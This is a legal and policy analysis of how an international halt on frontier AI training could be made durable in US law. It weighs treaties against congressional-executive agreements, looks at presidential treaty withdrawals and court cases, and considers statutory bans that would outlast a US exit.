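The figures for congressional-executive agreements, however, combine two kinds of agreement. As Cohen (2019) points out in his *Introduction to the Symposium* on the study, agreements that Congress approved after seeing the text may last about as long as treaties. Those it authorised in advance tend to end sooner. The comparison is shaky because there are few agreements of the first kind. But a halt would be so costly that Congress would probably insist on seeing the text, in which case the study gives little reason to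 prefer the Senate's approval to that of both houses.

### Why treaties might last longer

Nyarko's explanation builds on work by the political scientist Lisa Martin. Winning the support of two thirds of the Senate is difficult for a president, who may have to offer concessions and neglect other business. A president who expected to abandon an agreement would be unlikely to go to that trouble, so choosing a treaty can show other governments that the commitment is serious.

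If this explanation is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president is weak in the Senate and votes are hardest to get. Nyarko tested this in a draft of the study. A treaty's risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president was weak, and about 31 percent when the president was strong. The gap was wider under weak presidents, as expected, but only slightly, and Nyarko called the evidence preliminary. Presidents needed votes from the other party throughout the period, so the difficulty of getting a treaty ratified never varied much.

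He also suggests that a form of promise can become more serious simply because everyone treats it as more serious. Children who always keep a "pinky swear" but sometimes break ordinary promises will want to protect its reputation, even though linking fingers binds no one. Presidents might likewise save treaties for the promises they most intend to keep.

Both explanations are mainly about the president who makes the agreement, which limits their use for a halt. China would already know that a president who had fought for 67 votes was serious. It would want to know whether the next president would keep the halt, since that president would not have fought for those votes and might have won office by opposing it. The votes of the other party's senators are better evidence of that than the first president's effort.

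### What counts as a breakdown

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos objects that Nyarko did not account for how long each agreement was supposed to last. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she argues that many agreements end because the parties planned it. For example, the START nuclear treaty of 1991 expired in December 2009 at the end of its 15-year term, but Nyarko's study counts it as a breakdown because it then disappeared from the State Department's list.

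Planned endings are much more common among executive agreements. Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world included 76 with the United States, and among those, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. Many US food aid agreements have fixed terms. The United States made four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. The cooperation lasted a decade, but a series like this would look like repeated failure under Nyarko's method.

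Koremenos also argues that an agreement's long duration doesn't show deep commitment. The United States is bound indefinitely by the convention against racial discrimination, but she thinks that treaty required little change in what the country was already doing. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, also a treaty, had a fixed term but required importing countries to police export quotas, which went against US free-market principles. She thinks a short, renewable agreement can be more credible than a long one, which is also an argument against making a halt hard to reverse.

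Nyarko responds that an expiry date may reflect doubts about whether a party will keep its word. This is plausible for some agreements but hardly for food aid. The MIRI draft has no end date, so the useful comparison for a halt would be between treaties and executive agreements meant to last indefinitely. The study does not make that comparison, and the gap between the two forms might be much smaller among such agreements.

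The law professor Edward Swaine notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019) that *Treaties in Force* does not give the reason an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Only US withdrawal is good evidence that the United States is unreliable. The list can also make the United States look more reliable than it is, because agreements stay listed even if the government violates or ignores them. If a president stopped enforcing a halt but never gave notice of withdrawal, the treaty would still count as surviving.

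### Does the form make agreements last?

Even a perfect measure of breakdown would leave a selection problem. Presidents and senators choose which agreements become treaties, so if treaties last longer, the treaty form may not be the reason. If they reserve it for matters they expect to stay settled, such as a maritime boundary, those agreements will last longer whether or not the Senate approves them. Turning a fragile agreement into a treaty would then do little to strengthen it.

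Nyarko's controls remove part of this problem by, in effect, comparing tax agreements with tax agreements and defence agreements with defence agreements, and the difference between the forms remains. But one defence agreement might set up a permanent alliance and another a few years of joint training, and senators are more likely to demand a vote on the alliance. Only about 1 percent of the defence agreements in the data were treaties, so the estimate for a defence treaty with Mexico also depends heavily on how treaties on other subjects fared.

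Swaine doubts that presidents usually choose the treaty form to reassure other governments, and disputes all three cases Nyarko mentions in which foreign governments supposedly insisted on a treaty. The Senate, not the Soviet Union, forced the Carter administration to submit the SALT II nuclear agreement as a treaty. In 2002, Russia wanted a legally binding agreement on nuclear cuts, but the demand for a treaty came from US senators. The Philippines did ask for the US Senate's approval of an agreement on military bases, but the United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the agreement. If senators tend to insist on treaties for agreements with large, long-term effects, treaties could last longer because of that selection.

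Cohen also suggests that presidents are more willing to risk a Senate vote on lower-priority agreements and use faster forms of agreement when time matters. His example is a disability rights convention that the Obama administration promoted as matching existing US law. If presidents generally behave this way, many treaties have lasted because they required little, and their record would make the treaty form look more durable than it is.

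If 67 senators voted for a halt, other governments would still have good evidence that both parties accepted it, which is a sign of durability whether or not the vote itself made the halt more durable. But 67 votes for a statute would give them much the same evidence. The selection problem matters most to anyone who hopes the treaty form can replace political support, because existing studies give very little reason to think it can.

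### Thirty years of a costly promise

A halt would be much more demanding for the United States than most of the treaties in Nyarko's data. Treaties were most common in areas such as extradition, legal assistance and taxation, where both governments usually benefit from continuing. Under a halt, the country would have to give up a valuable technology for decades, and it would probably be more tempted to leave as chips improved. Arms control treaties are the closest comparison, but there are too few of them for a reliable estimate.

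The study also misses the most relevant withdrawals. The United States has withdrawn from three arms control treaties: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It signed the first in 1972, before the data begin. The data end in 2012, when the other two were still in force, so the study counts them as treaties that lasted.

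The Senate approved the missile defence treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. Each then lasted about 30 years, which is far better than the Iran deal's record and might be long enough for some versions of a halt. But even a nearly unanimous vote did not protect either treaty permanently. When the United States left the INF Treaty, after years of accusing Russia of violating it, only four of the senators who had served when the Senate approved it were still in office. The Senate's membership changes gradually, as Jay expected, but it could change almost completely over the lifetime of a halt.

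### Finding 67 votes

Neither party has held more seats since 1979 than the 60 that Democrats and their independent allies briefly had in 2009 and 2010. A president with that much support would still need seven senators from the other party to get a halt treaty through a full Senate. With a bare majority of 51, the president would need 16.

| Treaty | Year of vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
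| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74 | 26 | Passed |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48 | 51 | Failed |
| New START, on nuclear weapons | 2010 | 71 | 26 | Passed |
| Disability rights convention | 2012 | 61 | 38 | Failed |
| Montenegro's entry into NATO | 2017 | 97 | 2 | Passed |
| Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO | 2022 | 95 | 1 | Passed |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases | 2022 | 69 | 27 | Passed |

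Opponents can sometimes block a treaty without a vote. In July 2012, the number of senators publicly opposed to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached 34, enough to block it, and its supporters gave up.

*Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018* covers the years Margaret Taylor worked as a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The disability convention had failed just before she arrived. Several Republicans had signalled support but changed their minds after a campaign by groups including a homeschooling association, which said the convention would stop parents from teaching their children at home. Taylor says it would not have. The committee tried again, with two hearings, 13 witnesses and a resolution that answered the objections point by point. Opponents raised new ones, and the convention still lacked the votes.

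The committee did get 17 narrower treaties through, on subjects such as extradition, fisheries and plant genetics. Its staff picked treaties that could pass unanimously and tried to keep outside groups from noticing them. Montenegro's entry into NATO was the only other treaty that passed in those years. Taylor concludes that Congress's treatment of an agreement depends mainly on politics, including who feels they own the issue and who might lose an election over it. She doubts that Nyarko's findings will change this. She notes the irony that obscure agreements get the more durable form while major ones depend on whoever holds power. A halt could hardly avoid attention, so the committee's method would not work for it.

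The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is probably the closest precedent for a halt among the treaties the Senate has rejected. Its ban on all nuclear explosions would require governments to stop developing a technology in a way that others can check. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it a year later to the Senate, where the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee blocked it for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leadership scheduled a vote with less than two weeks' notice. Sixty-two senators asked for a delay once it was clear the treaty would lose, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent and a few opponents refused.

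On 13 October 1999 the test ban treaty received 48 votes in the Senate, four of them from Republicans. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. A halt would face similar objections about secret data centres and falling behind in military AI. A defeat can also last for decades, as the Senate has not voted on the test ban again in the 27 years since. The United States nevertheless went on observing the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992.

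New START shows how much a president may have to concede to get a treaty through the Senate. The treaty limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama signed it in April 2010. To win over Republicans, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. The Senate approved the treaty that December, with 13 Republicans in favour. The Senate's conditions required the president to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the weapons, and that he would seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Senate also recorded its understanding that the treaty left US missile defences largely unrestricted.

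Senators might attach similar conditions to a halt. They could demand money for chip factories or for military AI within the treaty's limits, which would leave a later administration hostile to the halt better prepared to resume large training runs. They might also weaken inspections. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that samples collected by inspectors in the United States stay in the country for analysis. Senators would probably also object to the MIRI draft's amendment procedure, which lets the US and Chinese governments rewrite the terms without returning to the Senate.

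The Kigali Amendment is a more encouraging precedent. It commits countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and 21 Republican senators voted for it. American chemical and equipment manufacturers had lobbied for it because they already made substitutes and wanted access to foreign markets. Developers of frontier AI would have no comparable substitute to sell under a halt. In 2020, Congress had also passed a statute phasing down the same gases, so American companies already had to obey the main restriction when the Senate voted on the treaty.

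## Whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress

Presidents have left many Senate-approved treaties without asking Congress, and no court has kept the United States in a treaty that a president wanted to leave. If this practice is lawful, a halt treaty would be less of an improvement over a political commitment like the Iran deal than its supporters hope. The treaty's notice period would slow down a president who opposed it, and ignoring that period would violate international law, but the president could still decide alone to leave. Congress has tried to reclaim some control over withdrawal, and the courts have not yet ruled on whether it can.

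### How presidents took over treaty exits

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1798, on the brink of war, Congress passed a statute declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually authorised or ordered the president to give notice of withdrawal, or approved the notice afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

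William McKinley's administration departed from earlier practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own. A State Department memorandum of 1909 still called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Withdrawal by the president alone became much more common under Franklin Roosevelt and was the norm by the end of the twentieth century. Congress rarely objected, perhaps because most of these treaties mattered little by the time they ended.

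### Goldwater v. Carter

The one case to reach the Supreme Court involved an important treaty, the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. In December 1978, Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end the treaty on 1 January 1980. The treaty allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses.

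A federal district court agreed with them in October 1979. The appeals court in Washington reversed the decision on 30 November. It relied heavily on the treaty's exit clause, which did not restrict leaving, and observed that no treaty had ever stayed in force against a president's wishes. Two weeks later, with the treaty about to end, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the district court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court did not hear oral argument.

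Six justices voted for dismissal but disagreed on why. William Rehnquist, writing for four of them, considered the dispute a political question, meaning one that Congress and the president must settle between themselves. He reasoned that the Constitution contains no rule on ending treaties and that different treaties might call for different procedures. He also noted that Congress could defend its interests through its own powers, such as those over trade and embassy funding.

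Lewis Powell rejected that reasoning. He thought judges could settle the question by interpreting the Constitution, but that the case had come too early because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter. The Senate had debated a resolution requiring its approval for ending defence treaties but had not held a final vote. If Congress had formally challenged the president, Powell wrote, the court would have had a duty to decide. Thurgood Marshall cast the sixth vote without giving a reason.

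Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument, and only William Brennan reached the merits. He would have upheld Carter's decision because ending the treaty was a necessary part of recognising Beijing, and the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognise governments. A president who wanted to leave a halt could not rely on that reasoning.

*Goldwater* showed that presidents could probably leave treaties on their own without being stopped, though it did not establish that they have the legal power to do so. The treaty with Taiwan ended on schedule, and later administrations have treated the case as support for their position.

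### What a later suit would need

A new challenge would have to overcome the political question doctrine, and Powell's opinion suggests how Congress could help. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court agreed to decide a dispute about a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports. The State Department had refused to follow the statute, saying it intruded on the president's recognition power. Eight justices thought that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges. If a president left a treaty in defiance of a statute, a court would face much the same task. Without such a statute, Rehnquist's reasoning would be harder to overcome.

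Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama, goes further in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). He argues that the Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine so much that treaty exits fall outside it, with or without a statute. He points out that the Constitution does not assign the exit decision to either political branch, and that courts often settle disputes about which branch holds a power.

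Standing may be the bigger obstacle. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. A general interest in seeing the government obey the law is not enough. Individual members of Congress usually fail this test because a president who bypasses Congress injures the institution rather than any one member. Under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), they might have standing if the president had in effect cancelled votes that would have decided the matter.

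Koh thinks private plaintiffs could challenge the US exit from the Paris climate agreement, since a coastal landowner can point to land that the sea is taking. People who fear dangerous AI would have a weaker claim to standing, because everyone shares the risk of extinction and a judge might call it speculative for as long as a suit could help prevent it.

### The record of exits

| Treaty | President | Notice given | Exit took effect | Main reason given |
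|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | Carter | December 1978 | 1 January 1980 | Recognition of Beijing |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | George W. Bush | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Plans for missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Trump | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russian violations |
| Open Skies Treaty | Trump | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russian violations |
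| UN climate convention | Trump | 27 February 2026 | Due on 27 February 2027 | Conflict with US interests |

The ABM and INF treaties each allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the MIRI draft. In both cases the president alone decided that this test was met. Thirty-two members of the House sued over the ABM Treaty in *Kucinich v. Bush*. A district judge dismissed the case in 2002, partly because they lacked standing and partly because he considered the dispute a political question, and they did not appeal. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025, after the US exit from the INF Treaty, that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

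The Open Skies Treaty is the most worrying precedent for a halt because Congress had legislated in advance and the president withdrew anyway. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. A 2019 statute required the president to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, but the Trump administration told Congress on the same day it gave notice to the treaty partners. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, then concluded that the 120-day rule was unconstitutional. Congressional leaders objected, but nobody sued and Congress took no formal action. Joe Biden chose not to rejoin the treaty.

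The climate convention of 1992 is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. In February 2025, Trump ordered Secretary of State Marco Rubio to look for treaties that conflicted with US interests, Scientific American reported. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The memorandum did not itself end US membership. The formal notice came on 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' official notification to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026). The United States is therefore still a party in December 2026. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* calls the exit unprecedented.

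Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote. The law professor Jean Galbraith has argued that the Senate's original consent survives a withdrawal, so the president could. Others think rejoining requires a new two-thirds vote. If they are right, 34 senators could keep the United States out of both the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A halt treaty would face the same uncertainty, and if a hostile president left it, a minority of the Senate might be able to block a return.

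### Who should decide

The prevailing view among scholars, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress if international law permits the withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. The main argument relies on a century of practice. Congress has tolerated dozens of presidential withdrawals, and courts often give weight to how the branches have long behaved when the Constitution does not address a question. Supporters also compare treaties with appointments, because the Senate must approve a cabinet secretary but the president can dismiss one without the Senate's consent.

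History supports presidents less than it first appears to. Anderson (2024), in *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO*, quotes the legal scholar Curtis Bradley, whose study of how practice changed found that, until at least the late nineteenth century, practice suggests that exits needed the approval of Congress or the Senate. If practice could shift this power to the president, it could presumably shift some of it back. And when Congress says nothing as a president leaves a minor treaty, it does not concede that it could never object.

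The Office of Legal Counsel went much further in its 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, claiming that Congress cannot restrict treaty withdrawals at all. It called leaving a treaty "quintessentially executive" and argued that the nation must speak to foreign governments with one voice. On this view, Congress may pass laws that carry out a treaty at home, but it may not control how the president uses the country's rights under it. The executive branch had not publicly claimed such an exclusive power before. As of February 2026, it had not withdrawn the opinion.

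Koh's mirror principle, at the other end, holds that leaving an agreement should require about as much approval from Congress as joining it did. A president could drop a true sole executive agreement alone but would need Congress to leave a treaty or an agreement that Congress had approved. The principle is intuitively appealing because the Constitution calls both treaties and statutes the supreme law of the land, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Koh also uses Rehnquist's remark that different treaties may call for different procedures to argue against a single presidential power to leave them all.

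In its strictest form, Koh's mirror principle would let 34 senators keep the country in a halt treaty against the wishes of the president, the House and most of the Senate. Some advocates of a halt want that, but it also gives a court good reason to hesitate. The framers required a two-thirds vote to make a treaty because they wanted entering one to be hard, but they may not have wanted leaving to be equally hard. The district court in *Goldwater* avoided the problem by accepting a majority vote of both houses as an alternative. The principle also conflicts with most modern practice, so a halt's drafters would be unwise to rely on it.

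Just Security's *No, Making the Iran Deal a Treaty Wouldn’t Have Stopped Trump*, published after the US left the deal in 2018, uses this record to dispute the claim that a treaty would have kept the US in. Carter and Bush had withdrawn from treaties without Congress and courts had dismissed the resulting lawsuits, so Trump's lawyers would have told him that he could do the same. The US exits from the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the climate convention have since strengthened the argument. It shows that Trump could have left an Iran treaty, but not that he would have, since a treaty with 67 Senate votes would have had more defenders in his own party.

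### The law against leaving NATO

Congress passed the strongest restriction so far on presidential withdrawal from a treaty in December 2023, as section 1250A of the annual defence act. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, the president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" the United States from NATO's founding treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The president must also consult the foreign affairs committees and notify them at least 180 days before acting. This appears to be the first statute that forbids a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally.

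The law would weaken a president's legal position even if the president defied it, under a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. If Congress has forbidden the action, a president can win only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 2015, in a later round of the passport case, which the Congressional Research Service thinks was a first under this test. The court stressed that its ruling covered the recognition of foreign states and not foreign affairs in general.

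Nobody can be confident how the court would rule on treaty exits. Anderson, who first proposed what became the NATO law, expects the executive branch to have a harder case than its 2020 opinion suggests. Congress might have a stronger case for limiting withdrawal from a halt than from NATO, because an alliance depends on the president's command of the armed forces, while a halt mostly regulates what companies may do with computers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce. A president might answer that frontier AI is a military technology.

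The NATO law would have two weaknesses even if the courts upheld it. Congress can authorise withdrawal or repeal the law by an ordinary act, so the law does not restrain a president whose party controls both houses and can overcome a filibuster. It also does not stop a president from bringing troops home or refusing to help an ally while the United States formally remains a member.

The law has not really been tested. In April 2026, Trump told reporters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026), but he did not give notice. By October, senior officials said there were "no plans" to abandon NATO allies (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*, 2026). The law may have helped to deter him, but so may the alliance's supporters in his party.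 Their effects are hard to separate because those supporters helped to pass the law.

### Money, lawsuits and Senate conditions

The NATO law also forbids using any federal funds "to support, directly or indirectly, any decision" to leave. A 2023 Senate bill would have kept this ban in place until two thirds of both houses approved the exit, but the final law lifts it on the same terms as the main prohibition. The weakness of such a ban is that leaving a treaty costs almost nothing, since a president only needs someone to write a letter and someone to deliver it.

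The ban may be more useful in court. In 2020, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the House could sue the Trump administration for spending money on a border wall against Congress's wishes. The panel reasoned that each house has a constitutional say over spending, so each suffers its own injury when a president ignores a spending limit. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision because the dispute had become moot. Anderson thinks the panel's reasoning would let either house challenge an exit from NATO.

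The Senate's original version of the NATO law would have authorised a lawsuit in advance, but negotiators for the two houses removed that provision, apparently at the House's request. Advance authorisation matters because a president's allies in Congress might block a vote to sue after a withdrawal. It would not guarantee standing, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can sue a president over a treaty exit. A new House is elected every two years, so the House's own authorisation would need renewing after each election unless it were in a statute.

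Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House on 24 September 2026. The bill would provide for court review and ban spending on a withdrawal from NATO that Congress had not approved. Any step towards leaving would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Raufoglu does not report a vote on the bill.

The Senate can also act earlier, by attaching conditions when it consents to a treaty. It often does this, and the Congressional Research Service lists restrictions on withdrawal among the conditions the Senate could attach. In 1919, Henry Cabot Lodge's reservations to the Treaty of Versailles stated that US notice of leaving the League of Nations "may be given by a concurrent resolution of the Congress". A president cannot veto a concurrent resolution. Lodge wanted to make leaving easier, and the reservation never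 took effect because the Senate rejected the treaty.

The Senate could consent to a halt treaty on the condition that the president not give notice of withdrawal without an act of Congress. The president who ratified the treaty would have accepted that condition in exchange for the Senate's consent, so Congress would have a stronger legal argument than if it added the restriction decades later. But the next president could still cite the 2020 opinion and ignore the condition, and anyone challenging the withdrawal would need standing to sue.

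Negotiators could strengthen any of these safeguards by requiring the domestic vote in the treaty. If Article XV of the MIRI draft required US notice of withdrawal to include a certified copy of an act of Congress, a letter from the president alone would not meet the agreement's terms. Other governments could then reject the letter under international law without waiting for a US court to rule. China might ask for a matching rule about its own legislature, but this would be a much weaker check because the Communist Party controls that body.

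### A notice of withdrawal in January 2037

Suppose the Senate has approved the MIRI draft as a treaty and Congress has banned large training runs by statute. A president who campaigned against the halt takes office on 20 January 2037 and that afternoon sends notice of withdrawal to the agreement's technical body, citing Chinese cheating as the extraordinary event. Article XV lets the withdrawing country decide whether such an event has occurred, so the president can give notice on thin evidence.

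If Congress has passed no law on withdrawal, the president's notice is probably valid both at home and abroad. Senators who sued would probably lose, as the House members did in *Kucinich*. Congress could pass a law cancelling the notice, but the president could veto it. Supporters of the halt would then need two thirds of both houses to override the veto, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives could defeat them. The treaty's opponents had a similar advantage when the country joined, because the Senate needed a two-thirds vote to approve the treaty.

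For the next 12 months the United States must still obey the limits on training, and it must export or disable its large chip clusters. A president who is withdrawing to build more powerful AI has little reason to comply. Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve who controls any exported clusters. The council acts by consensus, and the United States keeps its seat until the withdrawal takes effect, so it could veto every proposed destination and then blame the council for the delay. The chips could still be disabled at home, but only with the administration's cooperation.

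Scher and colleagues do not specify whether a country's exit fails if it keeps its chips. China could claim that it does. The UN has never accepted North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway. China could also impose sanctions or, if it had evidence that the United States was about to develop superintelligence, invoke the draft's provisions on force. On 20 January 2038, the administration declares the United States free of the agreement. American voters have not elected a new Congress in the meantime, because the midterms are not until November. What companies may then do depends on whether the domestic ban outlives the treaty.

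Suppose Congress had passed a law like the one on NATO, with a funding ban and a clause allowing either house to sue. A president who obeys it must notify Congress and wait 180 days, so the earliest date for notice is 19 July 2037 and the earliest exit is a year after that. The president must also win a vote, and 41 senators could filibuster an act allowing withdrawal. If the president's party has 60 Senate seats or abolishes the filibuster, the act passes and the law only delays withdrawal.

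The funding ban needs more careful drafting than its NATO model. A ban on any spending that supports withdrawal could also block spending on removing the chips. A president could then keep the clusters and argue that Congress had forbidden spending to dismantle them. The law should exempt removal and dismantling from the ban.

A president who defied the law would send the notice in January anyway and rely on the 2020 opinion. If halt supporters held the House, it would sue within weeks, and the administration would argue that the House lacks standing, that the dispute is political and that Congress cannot restrict exits. If the president's allies controlled both houses, neither would sue, even if the law allowed it. The case would then need a private plaintiff, and the best one might be a company that owns a large cluster and uses it only to run existing AI services. Withdrawal would oblige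 the government to take or disable the company's chips, which is a concrete injury. But if the president did not intend to touch them, a judge might find that the injury was not imminent.

A serious court case over withdrawal needs a notice period of about twelve months at minimum, and even then the courts would have to hurry. *Goldwater* passed through three courts in slightly less than a year, and the last of them skipped oral argument. With a shorter period, the courts would be very unlikely to rule in time. Finke recommends four months for an agreement of this kind, so that members could respond in time if an outsider began building a frontier data centre, which has taken as little as four months. This is a reasonable concern, but it conflicts with giving legislators and judges time to stop a rash exit.

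If the Supreme Court sides with Congress by December 2037, it can hold the notice unlawful and order officials to revoke it. The Vienna Convention allows a country to revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. If the ruling comes in February 2038, the other parties may already consider the United States to have left, and they would have to decide whether to let it back in. If the court sides with the president, the NATO law would probably be invalid too.

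A court ruling that blocked withdrawal in time would keep the United States in the agreement, but it would not make the president carry it out. The Congressional Research Service raises the same problem about NATO, where a court might block an exit but would struggle to make a president defend an ally. A president who lost the case could stop cooperating with inspectors and leave the domestic ban unenforced. The duty to dismantle the chip clusters applies only to a country that is withdrawing, so the ruling would also remove that duty.

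## The case for putting the halt in legislation

The main advantage of putting the halt in legislation is that a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by withdrawing the United States from the halt agreement. If Congress has made large training runs a crime, they remain a crime until Congress changes the law. The main weakness is that a president who wants to end the halt also runs the departments that enforce the ban.

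### Hathaway's argument

The law professor Oona Hathaway made the best-known case for approval by both houses in *Treaties' End* (Yale Law Journal, 2008), which argues that congressional-executive agreements should replace most Article II treaties. Part of her argument is that the treaty process is less democratic. The 34 senators who can block a treaty could all come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7 percent of the country's people, and the House, where seats follow population, has no vote on treaties.

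Her argument about reliability matters more for a halt. Congress can approve an agreement and pass the law that carries it out in one bill. After the Senate consents to a treaty, the president often has to go back to both houses for implementing legislation, which they can delay or refuse.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the gap between approving a treaty and carrying it out can be. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. The United States did not send inspectors its required declarations about private chemical plants until 2000, about three years late. A similar delay would far exceed the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives governments to find and monitor every large chip cluster.

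Hathaway also argued that a president has a weaker claim to leave an agreement unilaterally when both houses have legislated for it. Nyarko found that treaties last longer on average, but this doesn't refute her argument, because he mostly compared them with agreements that Congress had merely authorised in advance.

Some constitutional scholars think major agreements have to go through the Senate as treaties. Laurence Tribe made this argument in the 1990s against the agreement that created the World Trade Organization, but Congress approved the agreement by ordinary majorities. When a labour union and others challenged NAFTA on the same ground, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 as a political question. Presidents have usually sent arms control agreements to the Senate alone, but both houses approved the 1972 SALT I interim agreement, which froze the number of US and Soviet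 missile launchers for five years.

A halt with real penalties needs a statute either way, so the treaty route requires the votes of 67 senators and then a House majority. Hathaway's route requires a House majority and, in practice, 60 senators.

### A ban that outlives the agreement

A statute that makes it a crime to train a model with more than 10^24 operations would remain in force if the United States withdrew from the international agreement. Congress could lose this protection by tying the statute to the agreement, as it usually does in trade law. Under the 1993 act that put NAFTA into effect, the main provisions stopped applying to any country that ceased to be a NAFTA member. The implementing acts for several later trade agreements expire entirely when the agreement ends. A halt statute written this way would let the president end the domestic ban by giving the other parties notice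 of withdrawal. A ban on training "above the limits in force under the agreement" could fail in the same way, since no limits would be in force for the United States after it left. Congress would be safer writing the number into the statute and stating that withdrawal does not affect it.

Congress has used a statute to preserve part of a commitment after a president ended the treaty. When President Carter gave notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States still supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons. Unlike the treaty, the act doesn't promise to defend the island, but it has lasted 47 years.

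If the United States left the agreement because China was cheating, a ban that survives withdrawal would still bind American companies while Chinese companies ignored theirs. Some members of Congress would refuse to vote for such a ban. As a compromise, the statute could let the ban lapse if Congress voted that another major party had broken the agreement, but not if the president alone made that finding.

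### Congress's power to pass the ban

Congress also needs constitutional authority for the ban. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) offers the broadest support, because it allows Congress to implement a treaty with a statute it could not otherwise have passed. Two federal courts had struck down a 1913 law protecting migratory birds as beyond Congress's powers. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to implement it. The Supreme Court upheld the new law 7–2, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass whatever law was necessary and proper to carry it out.

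The Supreme Court could have reconsidered *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014), a prosecution for putting toxic chemicals on a mailbox. Six justices avoided the question by reading the chemical weapons statute narrowly. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that a treaty cannot add to Congress's powers. The court has become more conservative since then, so *Holland* may not last as long as a halt would need it to.

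Congress probably doesn't need *Holland* to enact a halt, because it can regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that this power extends even to marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use, because home growing affects the national market. Training a frontier model is a much easier case, since it takes thousands of expensive chips and usually produces something to sell.

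The constitutional power Congress relies on also affects how long the ban lasts. If the statute relied only on the treaty, a company could argue after a US withdrawal that the ban had lost its constitutional basis. Congress should therefore state in the statute that it is using its commerce power.

### The votes needed for repeal

If every seat is filled and everyone votes, a repeal bill needs votes from 218 of the 435 representatives. A bare majority of the Senate can pass a bill, but opponents can usually block a final vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. The president can then sign the repeal or veto it.

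| President's position | Senate practice | Votes needed to repeal the ban | Votes that can save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the halt | 60 votes to end debate | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 218 representatives or 41 senators |
| Against the halt | Simple majority | 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
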